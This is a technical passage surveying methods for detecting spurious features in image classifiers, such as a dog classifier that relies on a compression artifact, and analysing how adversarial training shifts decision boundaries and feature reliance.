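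Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, object that such a drop does not show that the spurious feature alone can trigger the class, so they looked for features that can. Using an adversarially trained network, they applied principal component analysis to each class to find the components, or directions, along which its training images differ most. A component can pick out a subgroup, such as the 15% of hummingbird photographs in which a bird feeder is visible. For each component, a program altered a plain grey image, by at most 30 in ℓ2 distance, to strengthen that component. For one hummingbird component, the result was a feeder without a bird.

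They then collected real photographs of feeders and red flowers without hummingbirds, and kept only those that the adversarially trained network and three standard ones all classified as hummingbirds. Two of the photographs showed bees on the feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Because of this selection, the photographs show that the error occurs but not how often.

A broader test used 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features, each showing the feature without the class object. Each model was scored on how well its class probability separated these from real photographs of the class, with 1 meaning perfect separation. ConvNeXt-L, a standard network trained on ImageNet-1k, scored 0.803 on average. A version pretrained on ImageNet-21k, where some of the spurious features have their own classes, scored 0.910. The adversarially trained network scored 0.630, but the comparison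 is somewhat unfair to it because the photographs were chosen partly by using its own components. Subtracting the positive contribution of the spurious components from its class scores raised this to 0.763, which is further evidence that the labellers had marked the right components.

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, extended Singla and Feizi's annotation to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They ranked the images in each class by how strongly the class's spurious neurons responded to them, so otters in water rank above otters on land. They then compared a model's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked images in each class. The accuracy gap varied more between classes than between models, and the per-class gaps of any two models had an average correlation of 0.69. The researchers infer that the training data influence such biases far more than the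 training method. That is plausible, though images without the usual surroundings may also be harder for other reasons, such as an unusual pose.

In 15.7% of the classes, models did worse when the spurious feature was present. Accuracy on "car wheel" was 54.2 points lower on images with a lot of car body, because the body is a core feature of several car classes. Many of these images show more than one object, so the errors may come from the labels as well as the model.

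| Work | Human labelling | Spurious features found | Do they affect other models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and Feizi | Five workers for each of 1,160 neuron–class pairs, covering 232 classes | 160, in 93 classes | Four standard models lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as on core regions |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | About 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 classes, and a check by a second person | 322, in 233 classes | Standard models gave the class label to photographs showing only the spurious feature |
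| Wang, Moayeri and colleagues | The same procedure as Singla and Feizi, for 5,000 neuron–class pairs | 630, in 357 classes | All 89 models did worse on images without the spurious features, by 10 to 30 points |

The counts are not directly comparable because Neuhaus and colleagues used stricter criteria. They still found the bird feeder, which the top five neurons for hummingbirds had not revealed because those neurons responded to similar images.

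An adversarially trained network can be reused on a new dataset. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues kept the features of a network adversarially trained on ImageNet and fitted only a new final layer, which takes minutes. On Waterbirds, a dataset of water and land birds placed on water and land backgrounds, this was enough to find neurons that responded to the background. The same procedure would probably find neurons that respond to the lawn in the dog photographs.

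### Features that nobody can see

Singla and Feizi's approach would probably not find the compression artifact. A person looking at the five photographs that most strongly activate a neuron would see five dogs, and a heatmap can't single out a pattern that covers the whole image. Adversarial training may also have removed the network's sensitivity to the artifact, in which case no neuron responds to it. Singla and Feizi warn that their approach may miss signals that have no specific location in the image. A list of visible spurious features is therefore no evidence that the dog classifier ignores the artifact.

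Explanations of the standard model are also unreliable here. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs with an added text tag, striped pattern or blurred background. They tested heatmaps, measures of reliance on a chosen concept, and rankings of influential training images. Heatmaps and concept measures could detect the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for, but worked less well for blur. When the signal was unknown, no method detected it conclusively, and heatmaps sometimes suggested a dependence that did not exist. In a study with 200 participants, none of the explanations tested helped people who had not been told about the signal. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes from a different evaluation that some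 *post hoc* explanations may work even for unknown signals.

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, search the model's internal representation instead, so the feature doesn't have to be visible. They compare images of different classes to which the model gives the same answer. In the dog example, these would be dogs and kitchens that the classifier labels "dog". Whatever they share is unlikely to be a dog. If v is the representation of an image, the method keeps only a part of it,

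$$s=Pv,\qquad P=A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top},$$

where the K columns of A span a small space of directions. Training adjusts A so that the model's last layer still answers "dog" from s alone, while s stays close to v. If the artifact causes the shared answer, its direction should lie in this space.

The method finds directions but doesn't show what they represent. To find out, researchers could sort photographs by the "dog" score computed from s alone and check which file property changes along the ranking. Held-out kitchen photographs preprocessed like the dog photographs would be especially useful, because a collection where the artifact always matches the label contains few informative errors.

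Zheng and colleagues then retrained the last layer so that s no longer predicted the class. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 80.3% with standard training to 90.8%. But an improvement after retraining is only weak evidence that the method identified the right heuristic, in this case the background, because retraining with random directions also helped on chest X-rays.

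### Changing the feature and watching the answer

A direct test changes the suspected feature. For models trained with a known signal, Adebayo and colleagues define a spurious score:

$$SC=\Pr\big[\,f(x\text{ with the signal})=j\ \big|\ f(x)\neq j\,\big].$$

Here f(x) is the model's answer on an image without the signal, and j is the class that the signal accompanied in training. The score is the share of images for which adding the signal changes the answer to j. The researchers classed a model as reliant if it scored above 0.85 and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. These limits are conventions, and a model that relies only partly on the signal will fall between them.

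Adding a tag is easy, but removing a lawn without changing the dog is not. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, let the classifier guide the edit. They use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a list of numbers and reconstructs the image from the list. A program moves the list along the gradient that lowers the classifier's output, usually until the output has fallen by 0.6, and reconstructs an edited image x′ from the result. It then shows x′ and x, the reconstruction from the unchanged list, to a second classifier and computes

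$$R=\frac{f_1(x')-f_1(x)}{f_b(x')-f_b(x)},$$

where f_b is the classifier under test and f₁ is the second classifier. If f_b detects dogs and f₁ detects lawns, a value near 1 means that the edit removed the evidence for both. A value near 0 means that the lawn classifier barely reacted. Because both images come from the autoencoder, flaws common to all its reconstructions should largely cancel.

As a check, the researchers added 0.3 times the output of an arched-eyebrow classifier to the output of a smile classifier. On their example face, this raised R between the smile and eyebrow classifiers from 0.01 to 0.97. They also found correlations in the training labels that the classifier did not use. For example, the labels "male" and "big nose" correlate strongly, but R between the classifiers for those attributes was low.

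The edit can only change what the autoencoder can represent, and reconstruction may remove a faint compression pattern. R can also be misleading if the second classifier learned to recognise lawns by the dogs on them. Removing the dog would then lower that classifier's output, and R would be high even for a dog classifier that ignored lawns. Cohen and colleagues recommend inspecting the edited images and using several second classifiers trained on different data.

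*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) centres on the distinction between a correlation in the data and a model's reliance on it. The method works with text, where a small program can decide exactly whether a pattern is present. A language model proposes patterns, and the method keeps those that predict a label in statistical tests on two separate parts of the data. It then takes examples where a pattern is present but its usual label is wrong, and tests whether the classifier gives that label more often than on comparable examples without the pattern. For the dogs, this would mean comparing kitchens that happen to have the artifact with kitchens that don't.

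A language model then edits the text to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. A second language model checks that the meaning is unchanged, and the program checks that the pattern is gone. The pattern is confirmed if the average probability of its label falls by more than a set threshold and the fall is significant in a paired statistical test.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten patterns on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their method confirmed that the language model BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa, a related model, on six. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it multiplied the odds of its associated label by about ten. In sentiment classification, removing predictive words without changing the sentiment had almost no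 effect, and the method confirmed none of the patterns.

The edits are imperfect. People who checked 100 of them found that 94 had kept the correct label. An edit may also change other properties of the text, and the language model removes patterns that occur together all at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge both problems. Images are easier to test this way if the original files still exist, because researchers can repeat the processing step itself.

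### The confirmation test for the dog classifier

The hypothesis is that traces of one preprocessing step cause the classifier to output "dog". Testing this requires photographs that were not used in training or in forming the hypothesis.

1. Take 1,000 dog photographs and 1,000 kitchen photographs for which unprocessed originals exist. Save each one twice, with and without the step, and keep every other setting the same. The difference between the two versions is the artifact in that photograph.
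2. Make a control alteration from this difference by taking its Fourier transform, randomising the phases and transforming it back. Phases determine how the waves line up, so the control has the same strength at every frequency, and the same ℓ2 size, but a different arrangement. Apply it to the kitchens without the artifact and the dogs with it.
3. Make a second control of equal ℓ2 size from lower frequencies.
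4. Record the classifier's answers. Repeat the main alteration on the control network trained on uniformly processed photographs.

Suppose both networks start by labelling every photograph correctly, with the artifact on the dog photographs but not the kitchen photographs. The following counts are invented for illustration.

| Alteration | Kitchens that change to "dog", of 1,000 | Dogs that change to "no dog", of 1,000 |
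|---|---|---|
| Artifact added to kitchens or removed from dogs | 910 | 640 |
| Same frequencies, random phases | 140 | 50 |
| Lower frequencies, same size | 30 | 20 |
| Artifact added or removed, control network | 20 | 10 |

The spurious score is 0.91, compared with 0.14 for the closest control, a difference of 77 percentage points. Each kitchen photograph received both alterations, so their effects should be compared within each photograph. Suppose the model's prediction changed only with the artifact for 790 kitchens, only with the control for 20, and with both for 120. If the two alterations were equally effective, the 810 kitchens where only one changed the prediction would split about evenly between them. With these counts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 74 to 80 points.

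Adding the artifact makes the classifier answer "dog" in 91% of the kitchens. Removing it changes the answer for only 64% of the dogs, so the classifier recognises the other 36% by something else, which could be their shape or the lawn. The removal test is needed to reveal this, but on its own it would understate how easily the artifact alone can produce a false "dog".

Other results would have changed the hypothesis. If random phases had worked as well as the artifact, the classifier would be responding to the amount of detail at those frequencies rather than to a particular pattern. If the lower frequencies had also worked equally well, the classifier might simply be fragile. If the control network had reacted as strongly as the original, the correlation in the training data would not explain the effect. Repeating the test on copies trained from other starting values, as in the transfer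 check, would show whether the dataset regularly produces the heuristic or whether it arose by chance in one training run.

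## How retraining moves the decision boundary

After confirming that the classifier relies on the artifact, researchers can retrain the classifier on photographs in which an adversary has altered the artifact. A classifier with only two inputs can illustrate the effect on the decision boundary, because the calculation is short enough to show in full.

### A worked example with two features

This example is illustrative, with invented numbers. Suppose a program has reduced each photograph to two numbers: x₁, which measures how dog-like the shapes are, and x₂, the strength of the artifact. The label y is 1 for "dog" and −1 for "no dog", and both are equally common. Given the label, the two numbers vary independently and follow normal distributions:

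$$x_1\sim\mathcal{N}(y,\,1^2),\qquad x_2\sim\mathcal{N}(0.1\,y,\,0.05^2).$$

Dog shape has a mean of 1 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. The artifact has a mean of 0.1 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.05. The artifact is ten times weaker than the shape but varies less relative to its mean, so its sign matches the label in 97.7% of photographs, compared with 84.1% for the shape.

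A linear classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "dog" when the score is positive. For data of this kind, the best weight for each feature is its mean divided by its variance:

$$w_1=\frac{1}{1^2}=1,\qquad w_2=\frac{0.1}{0.05^2}=40.$$

On dog photographs, the score then has a mean of 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5 and a variance of 1² × 1² + 40² × 0.05² = 5. The classifier is right when the score is positive, which happens with probability Φ(5/√5) = Φ(2.24) = 98.7%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. By symmetry, the accuracy on the other photographs is the same.

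If the artifact is absent from new photographs, so that x₂ has a mean of 0 and the same noise, the mean score falls to 1 and the variance stays at 5. Accuracy is then Φ(1/√5) = 67%. This is worse than ignoring the artifact, because the classifier still multiplies the noise in x₂ by 40. If the artifact instead appears in the photographs without dogs, the mean score is 1 − 4 = −3 and accuracy is Φ(−3/√5) = 9%.

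Suppose an ℓ∞ adversary can change each of the two numbers by up to ε. It does the most damage by pushing each number against the sign of its weight. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) shows that, for linear classifiers in general, this lowers the score for the correct label by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With ε = 0.2, the drop is 0.2 × (1 + 40) = 8.2, and 8.0 of that comes from the artifact. The mean score falls from 5 to −3.2, and accuracy falls to Φ(−3.2/√5) = 8%.

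Adversarial training replaces the originals with these altered examples. The artifact in an altered dog photograph averages 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, but the label is still "dog", so training lowers w₂. If w₂ became negative, the adversary would instead raise the artifact in dog photographs to an average of 0.3, and training would push the weight back up. The weight therefore settles at zero. The shape feature remains useful because it still averages 0.8 in altered dog photographs.

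Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, restate an earlier theorem that gives the best weights against an adversary for normally distributed classes. For independent features and an ℓ∞ budget, it reduces to

$$w_i=\frac{\mathrm{sgn}(\mu_i)\,\max(|\mu_i|-\varepsilon,\;0)}{\sigma_i^2},$$

where μᵢ is the feature's mean on dog photographs and σᵢ its standard deviation. The adversary takes ε off every mean, and a feature whose mean is below ε gets no weight. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) calls this soft-thresholding. With unlimited data, adversarial training with the cross-entropy loss leads a linear classifier to the same ratio of weights.

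For ε = 0.2, the shape has a weight of 0.8 and the artifact has a weight of 0, so accuracy is Φ(0.8/0.8) = Φ(1) ≈ 84% regardless of the artifact's value. For ε = 0.05, the shape's weight is 0.95 and the artifact's is 0.05/0.0025 = 20, still about 21 times as large.

| | Standard training | Adversarial training, ε = 0.05 | Adversarial training, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the artifact relative to the shape | 40 | 21 | 0 |
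| Accuracy on data as collected | 98.7% | 98.4% | 84% |
| Accuracy if the artifact vanishes | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| Accuracy if the artifact reverses | 9% | 22% | 84% |
| Accuracy under an attack of 0.05 | 91% | 92% | 83% |
| Accuracy under an attack of 0.2 | 8% | 18% | 79% |

The classifier in the middle column was trained with too small a budget. It still misclassifies most photographs when the artifact reverses, even though it is 92% accurate under the attack it trained against.

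The decision boundary is the line w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = 0. On a graph with the shape on the horizontal axis and the artifact on the vertical axis, drawn to the same scale, the standard classifier's boundary is almost horizontal, tilted only 1.4 degrees. A small vertical step, which changes only the artifact, therefore crosses it. Training with ε = 0.05 increases the tilt to 2.7 degrees. The tilt reaches 45 degrees when ε is about 0.098, and the line is vertical from 0.1 onwards. Nearly all the turning happens just before ε is large enough to cancel the artifact's mean, so a slightly smaller ε can leave most of the heuristic in place.

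As the boundary turns, the margin along the artifact grows and the margin along the shape shrinks. For an average dog, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.1, the standard classifier's margin is 5/40 = 0.125 along the artifact and 5 along the shape. After training with ε = 0.2, no change to the artifact alone can alter the answer, but the margin along the shape is only 1. The classifier used to draw on both features and now relies on shape alone, so it fails sooner when the shape evidence is weak.

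The calculation doesn't depend on whether the artifact is spurious. If x₂ measured the fine texture of fur, with the same mean and noise, adversarial training would discard it too, and accuracy would fall from 98.7% to 84% with no benefit outside the attack. A spurious feature with a mean of 1, such as a lawn, would keep its full weight relative to the shape. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a feature must still predict the label after the allowed perturbation to be kept.

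An example from Dan and colleagues shows why faint, widespread patterns are the easiest to remove. Two datasets each have 10,000 features with a standard deviation of 1, and an adversary can shift each feature by up to 0.06. In the first dataset, every feature has a mean of 0.06 times the label. In the second, one feature has a mean of 6 times the label and the rest are noise. Without the adversary, the best classifier makes about one error in a billion on either dataset. With the adversary, the best classifier can only guess on the first dataset, but the second remains almost as easy as before. Compression artifacts resemble the pattern in the first dataset because they are spread over a whole photograph.

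### The Gaussian theorem

Ilyas and colleagues prove a related result for an ℓ2 adversary, in which the features may also correlate with one another. They draw inputs from a normal distribution,

$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_*,\,\Sigma_*),$$

where μ* lists the means of the features and Σ* is their covariance matrix, which has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. Training estimates a mean μ and a covariance Σ by maximum likelihood, meaning that it looks for the values under which the data are most probable. The classifier then answers with the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, which in the two-feature example gives the weights 1 and 40.

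In the robust version, an adversary first moves each input by up to ε to make it as improbable as possible. The theorem gives what training learns for any budget below some threshold:

$$\mu_r=\mu_*,\qquad \Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma_*+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma_*+\tfrac14\Sigma_*^2}.$$

I is the identity matrix, and λ depends on the budget. For small ε, λ is of the order of 1/√ε, so it falls as the budget grows. With no adversary, λ is infinite and the formula returns Σ*. With an adversary, the classifier still learns the true means but treats every feature as noisier than it is. The added noise makes the most difference to features that had very little, and these are the ones a small alteration can overwhelm.

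In the two-feature example with λ = 100, the formula raises the artifact's variance more than sixfold, from 0.0025 to 0.0164, but the shape's only from 1 to 1.02. The relative weight of the artifact falls from 40 to 6.2. It cannot fall below 0.1, the ratio of the two means, so it never reaches zero. Dan and colleagues' theorem has the same property for an ℓ2 budget, so the difference from the worked example comes from the norm, because an ℓ2 adversary has to divide its budget between the features. Training against an ℓ2 adversary should therefore reduce the model's dependence on the artifact without eliminating it.

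Ilyas and colleagues interpret robust training as imposing a prior, an advance preference about which features to use. The adversary's norm sets the preference, and the budget determines how far it overrides the data. They also prove that, for a fixed total variance, an adversary does the least damage when the variance is the same in every direction. The vulnerability thus comes from a mismatch between a change's size under the adversary's norm and its size relative to the noise in the data.

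Robustness reduces accuracy in this model, but Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which it does not. Many classifiers separate the classes in that data perfectly, and robust training finds a robust one where standard training finds a fragile one. Robust training would do the same for the dog classifier if shape alone were enough to recognise every dog.

### Margins in deep networks

A deep network has no single list of weights, and its boundary can bend differently around each photograph. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, therefore measured margins instead. For an image x and a chosen set of directions 𝒯, the margin is the ℓ2 size of the smallest alteration within 𝒯 that changes the network's answer F:

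$$m_{\mathcal{T}}(x)=\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{T}}\lVert\delta\rVert_2\quad\text{such that}\quad F(x+\delta)\neq F(x).$$

The distance from an input to the decision boundary was estimated with DeepFool, which searches for the smallest alteration that changes the model's prediction. Projected gradient descent is less suitable because it searches for the most damaging alteration of a given size.

The first experiment used artificial data in 100 dimensions, where one direction determined the label and the other 99 contained only noise. A network with ten hidden layers learned to classify the data perfectly. Its median margin (the smallest change that moves an example across the decision boundary) was 2.5 along the informative direction, 12.4 when the change could combine all 99 noise directions, and 102 when it could combine only three noise directions picked at random. The network's classifications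 therefore depended mainly on the informative direction and very little on the noise. Even a linear classifier keeps some dependence on the noise, because in a finite training set the noise correlates slightly with the labels by chance.

Nobody knows all the informative directions in photographs, so the researchers used the discrete cosine transform to divide the images into frequency bands. Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10 the margins were more even, which suggests that the network used features from the whole spectrum.

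These patterns might have come from the design of the networks rather than the data. To find out, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the altered images. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies, although the new pattern was not an exact mirror image of the old one. This is strong evidence that margins depend on the features in the data.

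They then removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. A DenseNet-121, a common image network, trained on these filtered images had large margins at high frequencies and classified 89.7% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 93.0% for a network trained on the originals. A few more rounds of training on the filtered images also made an already trained network insensitive to high frequencies. The network trained on the originals had depended heavily on high frequencies, classifying only 27.5% of filtered test images correctly, although high frequencies added only about three percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images.

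A network can also regain a feature it has lost. In another experiment, a network trained on two versions of CIFAR-10, one with only low frequencies and one with only high frequencies, reached 57.3% accuracy on high-frequency test images. After 30 more rounds on the low-frequency version alone, its accuracy on those images fell to 10.0%, which is no better than guessing. Another 30 rounds on both versions raised it to 59.1%. For the dog classifier, this suggests that retraining should not end with a round on the original photographs, because training on them would again reward using the artifact.

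Adversarial training had a less predictable effect. It raised margins at all frequencies on all three datasets, with the largest increases at high frequencies. Yet the CIFAR-10 training perturbations had most of their energy at low frequencies and hardly any at high ones. On ImageNet, the standard network's margin at high frequencies was already much larger than the training perturbations. The adversary therefore cannot have caused the increase just by pushing images across the boundary in high-frequency directions.

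Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues propose that retraining moves the boundary because training is very sensitive to the exact position of the examples. They demonstrated this sensitivity on artificial data with two features, either of which could separate the classes. The first needed only a straight cut but differed little between the classes. The second differed a great deal, but the classes alternated along it in bands, so it needed a complicated boundary. When the class values of the first feature were less than 0.2 from zero, the network barely used it and relied on the bands. When they were more than 0.5 from zero, the network switched abruptly to the straight cut. Moving the examples a fraction of a unit along the first feature therefore changed whether the network relied on the second.

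The researchers conjecture that training tends to put examples of the same class into one connected region, ideally with a straight path between them, and that small shifts can make this easier or harder. They leave open whether other mechanisms produce the same effect. The artificial example proves that such switches occur. The same thing may happen during adversarial training on photographs; this is an inference, but it fits the measured margins well.

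Another experiment shows that the changes can be local. The researchers took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, replaced 100 randomly chosen training images with correctly labeled adversarial versions, and trained it a little longer. Test accuracy stayed at 90%. The distance to the boundary in the direction of the original perturbation increased greatly for the 100 altered images, but the boundary moved much less around 1,000 unaltered training images.

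### What this changes in the dog case

In the simple account of the dog classifier, as in the linear example, the model stops using the artifact because the adversary disrupts it. A deep network may also stop using an artifact that the adversary has hardly changed. For example, perturbations that mainly alter the brightness of large areas could shift the training photographs enough that the network ignores fine patterns.

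The images an adversary produces during retraining are then a poor record of which features the network stops using. Researchers who see only coarse, low-frequency perturbations might conclude that the artifact has survived, when the network no longer responds to it, and overlook that the network has also stopped using fur. If adversarial training also makes the control network from the confirmation test insensitive to fine patterns, this loss of sensitivity does not depend on a correlation between the artifact and the label.

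Training a deep network on a small set of adversarial examples, as in the experiment with 100 images, may correct those examples and little else. In the linear example, training on one altered photograph changes the weights and so moves the boundary for every photograph, but a deep network can learn to classify certain spaniels as dogs without the artifact and still rely on it for other images. Standard practice reduces this risk by altering every training image anew in each round.

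Researchers can check for it by measuring the margin in the direction of the artifact, which is the difference between the two versions of a photograph saved from the confirmation test. They can scale up this difference until the classifier's prediction changes, then compare the scaling factor needed before and after retraining. They must use photographs that the adversary never altered, because the margins around the altered ones will have grown in any case. A large increase on the new photographs would mean that the whole classifier has become less dependent on the artifact.

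### From texture towards shape

If adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to fine patterns, it might make them rely less on texture and more on shape. Researchers usually test this with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as an elephant with the skin of a lion. People mostly classify these images by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet often classify them by texture.

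Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, compared standard and adversarially trained networks on such images and on other altered photographs. These are the results for ResNet-50, with an ℓ2 budget of 3 and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255:

| Test images | Standard | Adversarial, ℓ2 | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.8% | 62.8% | 63.9% | – |
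| Cue-conflict images, answer matches the shape | 17.4% | 44.0% | 43.1% | 77.6% |
| Silhouettes | 48.1% | 60.6% | 58.8% | 75.3% |
| Edge drawings | 23.8% | 25.6% | 25.6% | 87.1% |
| Sketches | 61.3% | 59.4% | 60.5% | 91.6% |
| Photographs with changed contrast | 83.6% | 32.1% | 29.3% | 66.1% |

The shift towards shape is large, and the team found it in every network design for which they had both versions. In a small transformer, a type of network that compares image patches with one another, the share of shape answers rose from 25.6% to 46.8%. But adversarial training barely improved recognition of sketches and edge drawings, which have little texture. The networks therefore seem to depend somewhat less on texture without being much better at recognising shapes in general.

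Gavrikov and colleagues explain the results by frequency. Texture consists mostly of middle and high frequencies, whereas an object's overall shape needs low ones. A network that has become less sensitive to high frequencies will therefore tend to follow shape when shape and texture conflict. This agrees with the larger high-frequency margins that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured, and with *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020), which found that robust networks have smoother filters, which block noise in single pixels. The drop on photographs with changed contrast fits too, because these differ from ordinary photographs mainly at the lowest frequencies. Gavrikov and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is incomplete. For instance, on images with their texture replaced, adversarial training improved ResNet-50 but made the small transformer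 worse.

Cue-conflict images have also been criticised. According to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), the texture in these images includes colour and pieces of outline, so the test does not separate texture from shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, had 88 people identify the cues and found that they agreed fairly well on the shapes but poorly on the textures. The researchers also object to the usual score, which is the number of shape answers divided by the number of shape and texture answers combined. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The score can also rise just because a network gets worse at recognising textures.

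That objection applies only partly to the table, which gives the share of answers that match the shape, not the ratio. But a network gives only one answer per image, so a weaker response to texture can by itself raise the share of shape answers. The improvement on silhouettes, which contain no texture, is better evidence that shape gained influence, although the flat results on sketches limit what can be concluded from it.

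Even the starting point is in dispute. Instead of making cues conflict, some researchers weaken one of them and see how much accuracy falls. In earlier work of this kind, ordinary ImageNet networks lost more accuracy when shape was disrupted, which suggests that they rely on shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, reply that the alterations may have destroyed different amounts of useful information. They measure the damage with

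$$SDI=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}},$$

where J is the spread between the classes divided by the spread within them, computed from a fixed set of hand-designed image features. An index of 0 means that an alteration leaves the classes as separable as before.

One study used blur to weaken texture and a warped grid to disrupt shape, and compared the two at similar values of the index. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur than from warping, which suggests that they rely more on texture after all. This result depends on the hand-designed features, which determine how much blur is treated as equal to a given amount of warping. But it does show that comparing raw accuracy losses can give the wrong answer.

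The distinction between texture and shape is only a rough guide for removing spurious heuristics. The compression artifact resembles a texture, so a shift away from fine patterns should reduce its influence. But fur is also a texture, and it belongs to the concept of a dog. A higher shape score also cannot show that a dog classifier has learned the right features, because the classifier may be relying on a shape that is not part of a dog, such as the outline of a kennel.

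### How features compete during training

The theorems about normal distributions describe the best classifier, but not how a network reaches it. Feature-learning theory tracks the features at each step of training. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, apply it to a two-layer convolutional network trained on artificial images made of patches. Each class has a robust feature, which is strong but appears in few patches, and a non-robust feature, which is weak but appears in many. In the dog photographs, the robust feature might be an ear and the non-robust feature the artifact.

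Let A be how strongly the network has learned the robust feature and B how strongly it has learned the non-robust one. Let α and β be the strengths of the two features in a patch. Early in adversarial training, each round increases A and B by amounts roughly proportional to

$$A^2\sum\alpha^3\Big(1-\min\big\{\tfrac{\varepsilon}{\alpha},\,r_A\big\}\Big)^3\quad\text{and}\quad B^2\sum\beta^3\Big(1-\min\big\{\tfrac{\varepsilon}{\beta},\,r_B\big\}\Big)^3.$$

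The sums run over the patches that contain the feature. The quantities r_A and r_B start near zero and grow as the network learns the feature, because the adversary follows the network's gradient and can only attack features the network already uses. Setting r_A and r_B to zero gives standard training.

In Li and Li's simulation, one patch contains the robust feature with strength 2, and fifteen patches contain the non-robust feature with strength 1. The sum of the cubed strengths is 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one, so under standard training the network learns the non-robust feature faster. Its learning of the robust feature never catches up because the gradient fades, as it did in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR network.

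Adversarial training starts in the same way. As B grows, so does r_B, and because the budget of 1.2 exceeds the feature's strength of 1, the bracket for B can shrink to zero and B stops growing. For the robust feature, ε/α is 0.6, so the bracket never falls below 0.4 and A keeps at least 0.4³, or 6.4%, of its ordinary growth, which is enough to overtake B eventually. In the simulation, this happened at around the 150th pass through the data. Until then, the network classified unaltered examples perfectly but had no robustness. Researchers who stopped early would have seen a network that still relied on the weak feature and might have concluded that the method did not work.

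Li and Li prove that, for large enough inputs, standard training leads to the fragile solution and adversarial training to the robust one. In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (a dataset of house numbers), they also found that adversarial training strengthened robust features and suppressed non-robust ones. This evidence is somewhat circular, because they used an adversarially trained network to make the test images for robust features. The theorem covers only two-layer networks and a one-step attack, and Li and Li propose extending it to deeper networks and projected gradient descent.

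*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* reports an especially clear case of this competition, in the same kind of small network that Gorton and Lewis used. Of the 100 features, 30 were strong and 70 were weak. After adversarial training, the networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. At two of those levels, networks with standard training kept all 100. However, the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones and the networks had no labels to predict, so real features are unlikely to divide as neatly.

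*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) is a later theoretical study of a variation of adversarial training, in which a "student" network learns from the outputs of a robust "teacher" network. It explains that a very robust teacher can fail to make its student robust because the teacher's outputs can distort the order in which the student learns features. Training a new network on the outputs of a retrained dog classifier is therefore not a reliable way to keep the new network from relying on the artifact.

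In all these models, a feature is "robust" if it is strong relative to the perturbation budget. If most of the dogs happened to wear a bright red collar, and the collar were the strong feature and fur texture the weak one, adversarial training would favour the collar, just as it favoured the spurious feature in Tramèr and colleagues' small model.

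## Side effects of retraining and the other remedies

Adversarial training would favour the red collar over the fur because the collar is harder to alter. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show that this can happen with spurious features in general, and they measure the effect in real networks. Their results are the best evidence against using adversarial training to remove spurious heuristics.

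### Why an adversary can make a spurious feature more useful

If a model uses only core features, an adversary with a limited budget can use all of it to disturb those features. Giving some weight to a spurious feature makes the model safer, because the adversary has to divide its budget to disturb both. But if the model used only the spurious feature, the adversary would leave the core features alone, and they would become more informative. The best response is therefore to use a mixture, in which the spurious feature's share grows with the adversary's budget.

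Moayeri and colleagues work this out for linear regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. The inputs follow a normal distribution. The output depends only on the core features, plus noise, and the spurious features correlate with the core ones. If the adversary has a budget of ε in the ℓp norm, the adversarial loss is

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=\Big(1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\Big)\sigma_\theta^2+\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta\rVert_q\Big)^2,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

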